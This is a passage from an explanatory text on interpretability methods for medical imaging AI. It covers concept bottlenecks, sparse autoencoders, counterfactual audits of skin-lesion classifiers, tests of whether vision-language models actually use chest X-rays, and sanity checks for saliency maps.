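For a concept bottleneck model, someone has to choose the concepts before training and usually label them in many images. Aysel and colleagues also list a post hoc version for existing networks. As of 2024, DeGrave had not seen concept bottleneck models in clinical use.

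The main objection is that the estimates can carry information besides the concept. Suppose that $g$ gives asymmetrical lesions a value of 0.90 if there is a ruler in the photograph and 0.80 if there isn't. Both values classify the lesion as "asymmetrical", and the dermatologist agrees. But if $q$ multiplies the value by 20 and subtracts 17, the results are $+1$ and $-1$, so the diagnosis of these lesions depends entirely on the ruler. Training can produce this kind of leakage because it rewards accurate diagnoses, and the exact values can hold extra information that improves accuracy.

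Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 before the second step would close this channel, but it would also discard legitimate uncertainty and might reduce accuracy. Even with rounding, $g$ could rely on a shortcut, as a disease detector can. If doctors measured asymmetrical lesions more often, $g$ might have learned to recognise asymmetry partly from the ruler.

Prototype networks replace the list of concepts with pieces of training images. ProtoPNet, the best-known example, compares every patch of a new image with a set of stored prototypes and adds up the best matches:

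$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} \max_p s(z_p, q_j)$$

Here $z_p$ is the list of features for patch $p$, $q_j$ is prototype $j$, and $s$ increases as the two get closer. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of its class. We can therefore explain the network's answer by showing a patch of the input image beside the training patch it resembles, such as one beak beside another.

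The weighted sum is easy to interpret, but the similarity $s$ is not. It compares learned features, and two patches may have similar features because of compression artefacts too faint to see. A person who sees two beaks side by side will assume that their shape produced the match. The features of a patch can also depend on pixels well outside it, so the displayed crop may not contain the cause. To find out which properties of the patch matter, a developer can change one at a time, such as its hue or sharpness, and check whether the similarity falls.

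### Features that nobody chose in advance

TCAV and concept bottlenecks can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them without a list. A single number in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network can represent more properties than it has numbers by using overlapping directions. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each point $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

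$$u = \max(0, W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d u + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, and $u$ records how active each one is. Training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i u_i$$

so the reconstruction has to be accurate while the activity stays low.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and an image maps to $z = (0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can rebuild this point from the first two directions with activities 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, or from the third direction alone with activity 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the second. A researcher who looks at the images near this point may find that they all show stripes.

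But the network does not always use the lowest-penalty description of the point. If its later layers treat the two numbers separately, the "striped" feature exists only in the autoencoder's dictionary. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary and on $\lambda$, and no feature represents what the reconstruction misses. A feature is better evidence about the network once an experiment has shown that changing the feature's activity changes the network's answer.

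Researchers then have to name the features, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly. Aysel and colleagues warn that searching these images for a common pattern is laborious and very prone to human bias. A computer can also start from random noise and adjust it until the feature responds as strongly as possible, but the resulting images are often too abstract to interpret.

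SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues published in 2025, automates much of the naming of a network's components with a model such as CLIP. CLIP is trained on images and captions to give a picture and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers. SemanticLens takes the images that activate a component most strongly, uses such a model to turn each into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. The average can be compared with the model's list for a word, so a developer can type "ruler" and find the components closest to it.

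Finding a ruler component doesn't prove that it affects the diagnosis, so SemanticLens computes relevance scores using the same kind of backward calculation as layer-wise relevance propagation. We can stop this calculation at a hidden layer, before it reaches the pixels, and see how much of the model's output score passed through each component. A ruler component may be very active but have no relevance. If it has some, continuing the backward pass from that component alone gives a heatmap of where in the image its relevance came from. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses both concept names and their locations for training. A language model proposes parts such as "long beak", another model finds them in the picture, and the training pushes relevance into those regions.

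In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to separate two cues that lie on the same pixels. They trained a network to tell handwritten fives from eights on data in which every five was red and every eight was green. A heatmap over the digit would look much the same whether the network used colour or shape. They therefore replaced 3,840 of the grids of numbers inside CLIP's image encoder with the most similar ones from their network, and measured whether the hybrid better matched captions about colour or about shape. The colour captions matched better at first, and the shape captions matched better after they retrained the network on grey digits.

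The hybrid contained only 16.9% of the network's 22,720 grids, and it still matched some grey digits with "red" or "green". It also chose between captions that the researchers had written, so it could not have identified a cue that no caption described. In this experiment, it would have been simpler to swap the colours and run the original network again. The caption method is more useful when the cue is harder to edit.

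### Which concepts were enough?

A derivative or a relevance score rates concepts one at a time, whereas Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough for the model to keep its answer when every other concept in the vocabulary is removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the answer while every other concept stays. A set is minimal if none of its concepts is superfluous, so one image can have many such sets of different sizes.

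We can try this on the X-ray with the duplicate markers, treating the lesion and the two markers as concepts. The alarm goes off at a score of 2.5. The lesion and either marker together score 3, while the lesion alone scores 2 and the two markers alone score 1. The sufficient sets are therefore {lesion, first marker} and {lesion, second marker}. Removing either the lesion or both markers stops the alarm, but removing one marker doesn't, so the contrastive sets are {lesion} and {first marker, second marker}. Unlike the heatmaps, these sets show that the alarm requires a marker and that either one will do.

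To remove a concept from a real network, Canizales and colleagues edit the network's internal point $z$. They find each concept's direction by averaging CLIP's outputs for several captions, and fit linear maps between CLIP's space and the network's. One of their three erasure methods removes the part of $z$ that lies along the concept's direction $v$. If $z = (2,1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, that part is $2v$, so the point moves to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $v$. When there are several concepts, the method also preserves the strengths of the ones that should stay.

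A vocabulary of 300 concepts has $2^{300}$ subsets, and strictly proving that one set is sufficient would require testing it with every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the model away from its original answer. They can then check a set with a single run in which all other concepts are removed. The X-ray score satisfies the assumption because no patch lowers it. A skin classifier for which hair counts against melanoma might violate it. The lesion alone could produce "melanoma", the lesion with hair "benign", and the lesion with hair and a ruler "melanoma" again. Testing the lesion alone would then wrongly suggest that it is sufficient. The paper reports evidence that the assumption is reasonable for its models but does not prove it.

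The paper applies the method to five image classifiers for photographs of animals and objects or for satellite images. Many images had hundreds of minimal sets, and one search on images of lakes that a network had mistaken for pasture found more than 10,000 per image on average. But the same short sets recurred. In the four groups of images that the paper examines most closely, at least one of the erasure methods gave five or fewer sets that together covered every image. For ships, "harbour" alone could be sufficient, which suggests that the network was using the surroundings.

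Some of the sets make little sense. "Fairy" and "coal" were among those that covered the most satellite images of annual crops, and one set for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The direction labelled "fairy" probably stands for something else. Canizales and colleagues suspect that one type of network had the least sensible explanations because its map to CLIP was poor. For the same type, one erasure method often changed the answer just by rebuilding $z$ from the vocabulary, before erasing anything. The sets reliably describe the edited points, but how well they describe the original network depends on the editing.

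### Images that get another answer

A counterfactual image needs no vocabulary. We look for a new image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the original and $y'$ is the answer we want instead. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives that answer, $d$ measures how far the new image is from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a change. If the model called a lesion malignant and $x'$ differs only in being paler, the darkness of the lesion contributed to the answer.

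Searching directly for the smallest pixel change that alters the model's answer usually gives a useless picture. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image runs from 0 to 1, that the score's gradient with respect to each value is either 0.001 or −0.001, and that the score is roughly linear for small changes. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would then raise it by $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01$, or about 1.5. That could be enough to change the answer, yet the image would look the same. A tiny change designed to alter a model's output is called an adversarial perturbation.

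Such a change satisfies the formula, and the model does respond to it, but it has no property that a person could recognise or that is likely to vary between ordinary photographs. A counterfactual image must therefore also look like a realistic picture of the same kind. Researchers enforce this by making the change with a generative model that has learned to produce such pictures.

Many earlier systems used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, saw particular promise in this approach for medicine, where the relevant information often lies in texture and structure rather than location.

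Newer systems often use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient can push the picture towards the desired answer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) reports that this can add signs of disease to a healthy retina while preserving the patient's blood vessels and optic disc, and that experts found the results realistic. The gradients came from robust classifiers, which are hard to fool with small changes to an image. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, someone still has to check that the same images change that classifier's answer. A realistic picture may also be medically impossible, and *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) recommends that counterfactuals be physiologically plausible.

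The generator can introduce changes that have no effect on the classifier. Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier technique, trained its discriminator to compare generated images with real ones that the classifier scored similarly. Suppose many of the lesions the classifier calls malignant have a ruler next to them, but rulers don't affect its score. Adding a ruler makes a generated image resemble those images more closely, so the generator learns to add one. A person comparing the pictures would then wrongly conclude that the classifier uses rulers.

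DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, changed the discriminator so that it compares generated images with all real ones. The ruler then brings no advantage. Their generator minimises

$$L_G = L_{GAN} + 3 L_{rec} + L_f$$

The first term falls when the discriminator classifies the image as real. $L_{rec}$ falls when the generator can turn the altered image back into the original, which keeps the two similar. $L_f$ falls when the classifier's output matches the requested value. The previous version gave similarity a weight of 100 instead of 3. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight step by step, judging by eye, until the differences were large enough to see, so the size of even a "minimal" change depends on how visible its makers want it to be.

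The new discriminator removes one source of irrelevant changes, but others remain. If two properties nearly always occur together in real photographs, a generator that changes one may have to change the other to keep the image realistic. The generator may also be unable to draw a cue that the classifier uses, in which case the explanation will omit it.

### An audit of skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues used this generator to find out what five skin-lesion classifiers respond to. They posted a preprint in May 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), that December. According to the preprint, they first made heatmaps with three common methods, but these suited the task poorly because the properties dermatologists use, such as uneven pigment or the number of colours, overlap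 or spread across the image.

Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps that anyone could download, and the researchers extracted the networks from the app files. Two were academic models. The last was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition, with 3 networks instead of 90. The task was to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For the audit, the researchers used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third set of 282 photographs, which they could not have seen in training.

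The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier and each kind of image, ten in all. From each original, a generator made two counterfactuals, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Comparing these with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because anything the generator does to every image will appear in both. The researchers kept a pair only if its images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and had no visible artefacts, and they kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. That left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs, which gave 960 pairs.

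Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which image was the "malignant" one, and the order was random. They first said which image looked more like melanoma and then recorded every difference they could see. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could still add to. The researchers counted a property as pointing towards malignancy if it was stronger in the "malignant" image at least twice as often as in the benign one, and the other way round for benign.

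Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers and appeared in the majority of pairs. It usually pointed to melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. A larger number of colours usually did too. Other cues varied from one classifier to another:

| Classifier | Origin | Some of the cues in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic | Irregular pigment networks; pinker images look more benign |
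| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic | Darker lesions look more benign in dermatoscope images; skin grooves look benign |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Irregular pigment networks; pinker images look more malignant; skin grooves look benign |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Irregular pigment networks; white spots; prominent pores or follicles |
| SIIM-ISIC | Competition model, rebuilt | Blue-white veil over the lesion; image brightness and colour temperature; darker surrounding skin looks malignant |

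ModelDerm's reversal on pigment occurred in a type of image absent from its training data. The reversal also explains one of its mistakes, in which it classified a melanoma as benign partly because the lesion was dark.

Several cues came from the skin around the lesion. Hair usually made a benign prediction more likely in dermatoscope images, but could make a malignant one more likely in clinical photographs. Brown spots pushed some classifiers towards malignant and others towards benign. It is not always obvious whether a classifier should use a cue. Brown spots can reflect sun exposure, which is a real risk factor for melanoma, although no established diagnostic guideline uses them. Relying on the photograph's colour balance is much harder to justify.

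An audit like this can identify a cue without explaining how the classifier came to use it. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior researchers, suggests that a training set may have happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. This would fit the cases in which hair counted as a sign of malignancy, but not those in which it counted as a sign of a benign lesion. Developers would have to examine the training data before deciding whether to correct the fault by collecting other images or retraining on counterfactual ones.

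DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a computed amount and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's predictions of malignancy and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had indicated. This is strong evidence that colour affects the predictions, because the shift changed nothing else and didn't involve the generator. The researchers had no reliable way to change most of the other cues in isolation, such as an irregular pigment network, so the evidence for those is still the generator's images and the dermatologists' descriptions.

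The colour test also shows that how often a cue appears is a poor measure of its importance. Dermatologists recorded a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed most, falling by 0.17 on average. A cue can appear often because it is easy to see or because the generator can change it easily.

For clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it pointed towards malignancy for every classifier. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers may rate lesions on dark skin as more dangerous, or they may respond to dim lighting. The images can't distinguish these explanations because the generator may have merged skin tone with lighting. DeGrave and colleagues consider both worrying, because even a dependence on lighting could affect patients with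 dark skin more, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

The dermatologists' opinions were a poor guide to which classifier was best. Scanoma's results matched their opinions about which image looked malignant most often, although other classifiers were more accurate. Sometimes Scanoma and the dermatologists made the same mistake. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy of it.

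The audit covers only cues that appear reasonably often in realistic images and that a dermatologist can notice and describe. Networks may also use other cues. DeGrave points out that networks can infer a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult, and race from several kinds of radiological image. Later researchers designed visible retinal features by hand and found some that differ between the sexes, but these explained only part of the networks' accuracy.

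## Can a vision-language model explain its own answer?

The dermatologists who audited the skin-lesion classifiers had to compare pairs of images to work out what each classifier responded to. A user of a vision-language model can instead ask it to explain its answer. The model might reply that an X-ray shows pneumonia because there is an opacity in the left lower lobe, and it may give a box around the opacity. The explanation uses a doctor's vocabulary, and the user doesn't need access to the model's internals to get it. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer.

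### Where the reason comes from

A vision-language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an image $x$ and a question $q$, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text $y_{<t}$ that it has written so far:

$$p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

A vision-language model calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Radiology reports that mention pneumonia often mention an opacity too, so a model can learn to write "opacity" near "pneumonia" regardless of what led it to the diagnosis.

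An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning before the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this order. It first prompts the model for an explanation that mentions only relevant objects, then prompts it for the answer with the explanation still in the input. The reasoning can then affect the answer, but it may not. A model that responds to a hospital marker could write a paragraph about the lungs and then answer "pneumonia" whatever the paragraph contains.

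A marked region has the same weakness, because the model can write the coordinates of a box as text, like the rest of its output. *VIGOR* (2026) distinguishes linking the generated words to image regions afterwards from identifying the evidence the model used during prediction.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by editing that reasoning. They might replace "opacity in the left lower lobe" with "both lungs are clear" and request the answer again. If the model still answers "pneumonia", the answer didn't depend on that phrase. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may follow any text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that this tendency is the main confounder in medical tests of this kind.

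Training a model on written rationales can make its explanations look better while weakening their connection to its decisions. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports results for four open models before and after such training. The average score for how well the rationales were grounded in the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, but the score for how much decisions responded to changes in the relevant visual evidence fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

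Researchers can also ask a model to state a rule in advance, such as calling an apple red if at least half of its skin is red, and then show it apples with more or less red. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reports that people follow their own stated rules but vision-language models don't. It also cites earlier evidence that models' reasoning rarely mentions a biasing cue in the image, but more often mentions one in the text. The hospital marker would be one of these rarely mentioned image cues.

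### Answers about missing images

One simple check is to ask a model to interpret an image without supplying one. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked four open models to interpret a chest X-ray and reason step by step, but attached no X-ray. All four reported disease findings every time. The paper also cites *MIRAGE* (Asadi and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that frontier models can reach high benchmark accuracy without an image.

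Whether a vision-language model answers without the image depends on the model and the prompt. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked for one-word answers about particular findings. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every such question, while Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of the answers it had got right with the X-ray. When the researchers sent a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, Gemma usually replied that it couldn't answer because there was no chest.

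A model that notices when an image is missing may still make little use of an image it is given. Removing the image also shows a model's default answer more than its normal behaviour. The three multimodal models that normally used the X-ray answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding with random noise or the cat in its place. Their accuracy then depended only on how many of those questions had "no" as the correct answer.

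### Swapping the X-ray and keeping the question

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore put more weight on a test in which the model always receives a real X-ray. They wrote 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 452 asked about a finding that was present and that a radiologist had drawn a box around. Another 1,400 asked about a finding that was present in 650 cases and absent in the other 750. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray correctly.

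They tested eight systems with openly available weights on these questions. Five were multimodal models, which received the image and the question. Two were language models that received only the question. The last, RAD-DINO, was an image encoder with a separate simple classifier for each finding. It received no text and answered only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present.

For each of those 1,852 questions, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. In a same-label swap, the new patient also has the finding if the first one did, and lacks it if the first one didn't. In an opposite-label swap, the correct answer reverses. Three measures summarise what happens to the answers that were correct on the original X-ray:

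- $K$ is the percentage that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- $C$ is the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap.
- $D = C - (100 - K)$ is the extra change that occurs when the label changes.

Suppose a system keeps 80% of its correct answers under the same-label swap and changes 55% under the opposite-label swap. Replacing the patient alone changes the other 20%, so $D = 55 - 20 = 35$. A system that flips a coin changes about half its answers under either swap, and one that always answers "yes" changes none. Both get a $D$ of about 0. The researchers need both swaps because a system that flips a coin could get a $C$ of 50.

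| System | Input | Accuracy on all questions (%) | $K$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| RAD-DINO | Image | 72.2 (1,852 questions) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
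| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B gave only "yes" answers, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three multimodal models and RAD-DINO followed the label to some extent. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

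The systems that used the image still changed only about half of their correct answers when the label reversed. A system can use the replacement X-ray but misread it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it ignored the image. Even RAD-DINO, which used only the image, had a $C$ of just 59.5. $C$ therefore measures skill as well as use of the image. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since a program extracted them from radiology reports.

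MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without seeing any X-rays, a higher score than two of the models that did see them. It declined some questions, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 49.8%. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. This helped on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, since answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on those questions, compared with about 87% for Gemma.

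Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging accuracy on "yes" questions with accuracy on "no" questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that required the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4% and the text-only model's was 53.0%. On the questions that both models answered, Gemma was 10.4 points ahead.

A positive $D$ shows that answers depend on something in the image that varies with the label, though not necessarily the disease. The replacement X-rays could also differ in medical devices, other findings and how the hospital took the picture. A model that recognises pneumothorax by the chest tube could therefore do well on the swap test.

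To test whether the answers depended on the location of the finding, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologists' boxes. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. A black rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position, changed between 9.6% and 15.3% of them. The box therefore mattered more than an arbitrary region, though for Qwen the difference was only 4 points.

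These percentages are hard to judge because even a perfect reader would not change every answer. The two radiologists who took the same test changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. Evidence often remains outside the box, and the boxes are imprecise. When two radiologists reviewed 120 of them, one judged 58 accurate and the other 47.

The models' confidence did not help identify answers that depended on the box. Gemma gave an average probability of 97.9% to correct answers that changed when the box disappeared and 99.7% to those that didn't.

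The two radiologists also read 200 original X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the image made most of their errors by reporting findings that weren't there. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224. On another set of 80 cases, in which the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes" and beat all three radiologists who took part.

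The audit shows which of these systems used the image under these prompts. The systems answered in single words, so it did not test whether any stated reason was true. It also included no closed models, because the researchers wanted token probabilities and fixed settings. The swaps require only the answers, so anyone who can query a closed frontier model could run them. They could also ask for a reason each time and check whether it changes with the X-ray. A reason that stays the same when the opacity disappears would be clearly wrong, but one that changes could describe the new image well and still explain the decision poorly.

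### Tracing a generated answer back to the image

We can use attribution to check a stated reason against the model's behaviour. A classifier gives one score for "pneumonia", but a vision-language model gives a probability for each token in its reply, so we have to choose whether to explain a single word or the whole text.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested 11 existing attribution methods on six open models. To get cases in which they knew where the model's evidence was, they started with findings that experts had boxed in three X-ray collections (ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR). They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered the area outside the box.

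Between 1.4% and 20.3% of the questions passed, depending on the model, the collection and whether the model reasoned first. Answering directly, Gemma3-4B got 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions right, but only 3.0% passed all the checks. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that habitually answered "yes" would again look accurate. Not every failure shows reliance on the wrong evidence, because some evidence may extend beyond the box and an imperfect edit may leave traces of the finding.

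The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the experts' box. Their main score divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. One method asked the model to point to its evidence. For direct answers, its boxes scored 8.2% on ImaGenome, 2.5% on VinDR-CXR and 7.6% on PadChest-GR. Editing had already shown that the answers in these cases depended on the region in the experts' box, so the models were poor at pointing to evidence they had used.

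MedFocus, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, removes a named part of the anatomy from an X-ray and checks what happens to the model's reply. To locate these parts, it starts from a normal X-ray with 11 known regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. A calculation called optimal transport finds a way to rearrange the brightness of that X-ray into the pattern of the new one with little movement, and the regions move with it. MedFocus allows the two X-rays to differ in total brightness, because disease can change how much light or dark tissue there is. A segmentation model then tidies the outlines.

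MedFocus blacks out the box around each region $c$ in turn. It keeps the original reply and recomputes the probability of every token in it, without letting the model write a new one. The region's score is the total drop in log-probability:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t} \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}_c$ is the X-ray without region $c$. Suppose that blacking out the heart lowers the probability of one token from 0.9 to 0.45 and of another from 0.8 to 0.4. Each halving adds 0.69, so $\Delta_c$ is 1.39. A third token whose probability rises adds nothing. MedFocus reports the region, or predefined group of regions, with the highest score. If $e^{-\Delta_c}$ stays at 0.75 or above for all of them, it concludes that no single region was responsible and marks the entire image. Here $e^{-1.39}$ is 0.25, so the heart counts.

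For direct answers, MedFocus scored 54.3% on ImaGenome, 14.9% on VinDR-CXR and 33.0% on PadChest-GR, compared with 39.2%, 13.6% and 22.7% for the best existing methods. The improvement is small on VinDR-CXR and largest on ImaGenome, which is also the source of MedFocus's list of regions. That list is fixed and contains only anatomy, which limits what the method can find. If a hospital marker in the corner of the image influenced the answer, MedFocus would at best report that no region mattered.

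Long replies cause another problem because small drops in token probability add up. If blacking out a region lowers the probability of each of 100 tokens by 1%, $e^{-\Delta_c}$ falls to 0.37, well below the cutoff. Xiong and colleagues found that cases where a model used no region at all were less common when it reasoned step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models engage more with the anatomy. The longer text could also explain part of the difference.

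Keeping the reply fixed also affects the result, because once the text contains "the heart is enlarged", a final "yes" may remain likely even after the heart is removed from the image. The drop in probability will then appear at "enlarged". This helps identify which phrases depend on the image, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without seeing the heart. Xiong and colleagues mention regenerating the reply as a possible extension.

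Attributions can also be used in training. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute heatmaps for the words a model generates and reward the model when the heatmaps overlap with boxes drawn by people. They report more faithful reasoning and better performance. But after such training, a heatmap in the expected place is weaker evidence that the model relied on that part of the image, because the training rewarded the heatmap directly.

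### What radiologists' recorded reasoning adds

To judge whether a model's stated reason is good, we need to know how experts reason about the same image. Sharma and colleagues collected 103,592 spoken interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The readers talked through each image while dragging a cursor over the areas they were considering. The recordings therefore show where readers deliberately pointed, which may differ from where they looked. After about two minutes, the readers could consult the original report.

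In a blinded comparison on 300 X-rays, three other radiologists rated these interpretations and the reasoning of three models from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.81 for the human interpretations, 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two closed models were weakest at stating where a finding was, scoring 3.79 (GPT 5.2) and 3.50 (Claude Opus 4.5), compared with 4.88 for the human readers. These ratings measure whether the reasoning is correct and well supported, not whether it is faithful.

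The recordings also show that there is no single correct rationale, so a model's rationale is not wrong merely because it differs from one radiologist's. When two people read the same X-ray, the areas they marked overlapped by 60% on average, but their wording had a mean similarity of only 0.35, where identical texts score 1.

Sharma and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the recorded reasoning and cursor positions. They blacked out the region that showed each finding and checked whether the model still reported it. The original model still reported the finding in 19.6% of cases, and the trained one in 4%. Training on the reasoning alone lowered the figure to 6%, so the cursor data made little difference on this test.

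The result suggests that the trained model relies more on the relevant region. But the researchers do not describe a control with the black rectangle elsewhere, and a model that stops reporting findings whenever a rectangle appears would also do well. The trained model was one of the four that reported findings every time when there was no X-ray, so it had not learned to respond to a missing image as it had to a missing region.

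Training also did not make the model's heatmaps resemble the radiologists' cursor traces. The average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps and the traces was 0.083 after training on reasoning alone and −0.004 after adding the cursor data. The model may use the image differently from a radiologist, or Grad-CAM may not show what the model uses.

Another of their experiments tested whether the models' reasoning correctly described a patient's condition as having improved or worsened. The researchers gave the models a series of X-rays from one patient, either in the correct order or reversed. Reversing the series turns an improvement into a deterioration, so a model that relies on the images should reverse its description too. The trained model described the change correctly in 95% of cases with the X-rays in the correct order and 87% with them reversed. For MedGemma 1.5, the figures were 59%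 and 24%.

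## How can we tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Researchers test an explanation by using it to predict what would happen if they changed the model or the image, then making the change and checking the prediction. Most of these tests are for heatmaps, and a heatmap can pass any one of them and still misdescribe the model.

### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a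 network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their pictures changed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their pictures hardly changed, even when every weight was random. These pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the heatmap for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several groups of layers. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero when the signs were taken into account. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright shapes in the photograph show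 up whatever the gradients are. Someone looking at a single-colour heatmap would not notice the change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome also depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. In a photograph of one object on an empty background, a trained network and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels, so a heatmap that barely changes is weaker evidence against the method.

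Passing the weight-randomization test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights. A method that used the weights as the seed for random noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. The plain gradient also passes, even though it gives the duplicate hospital markers no attribution.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

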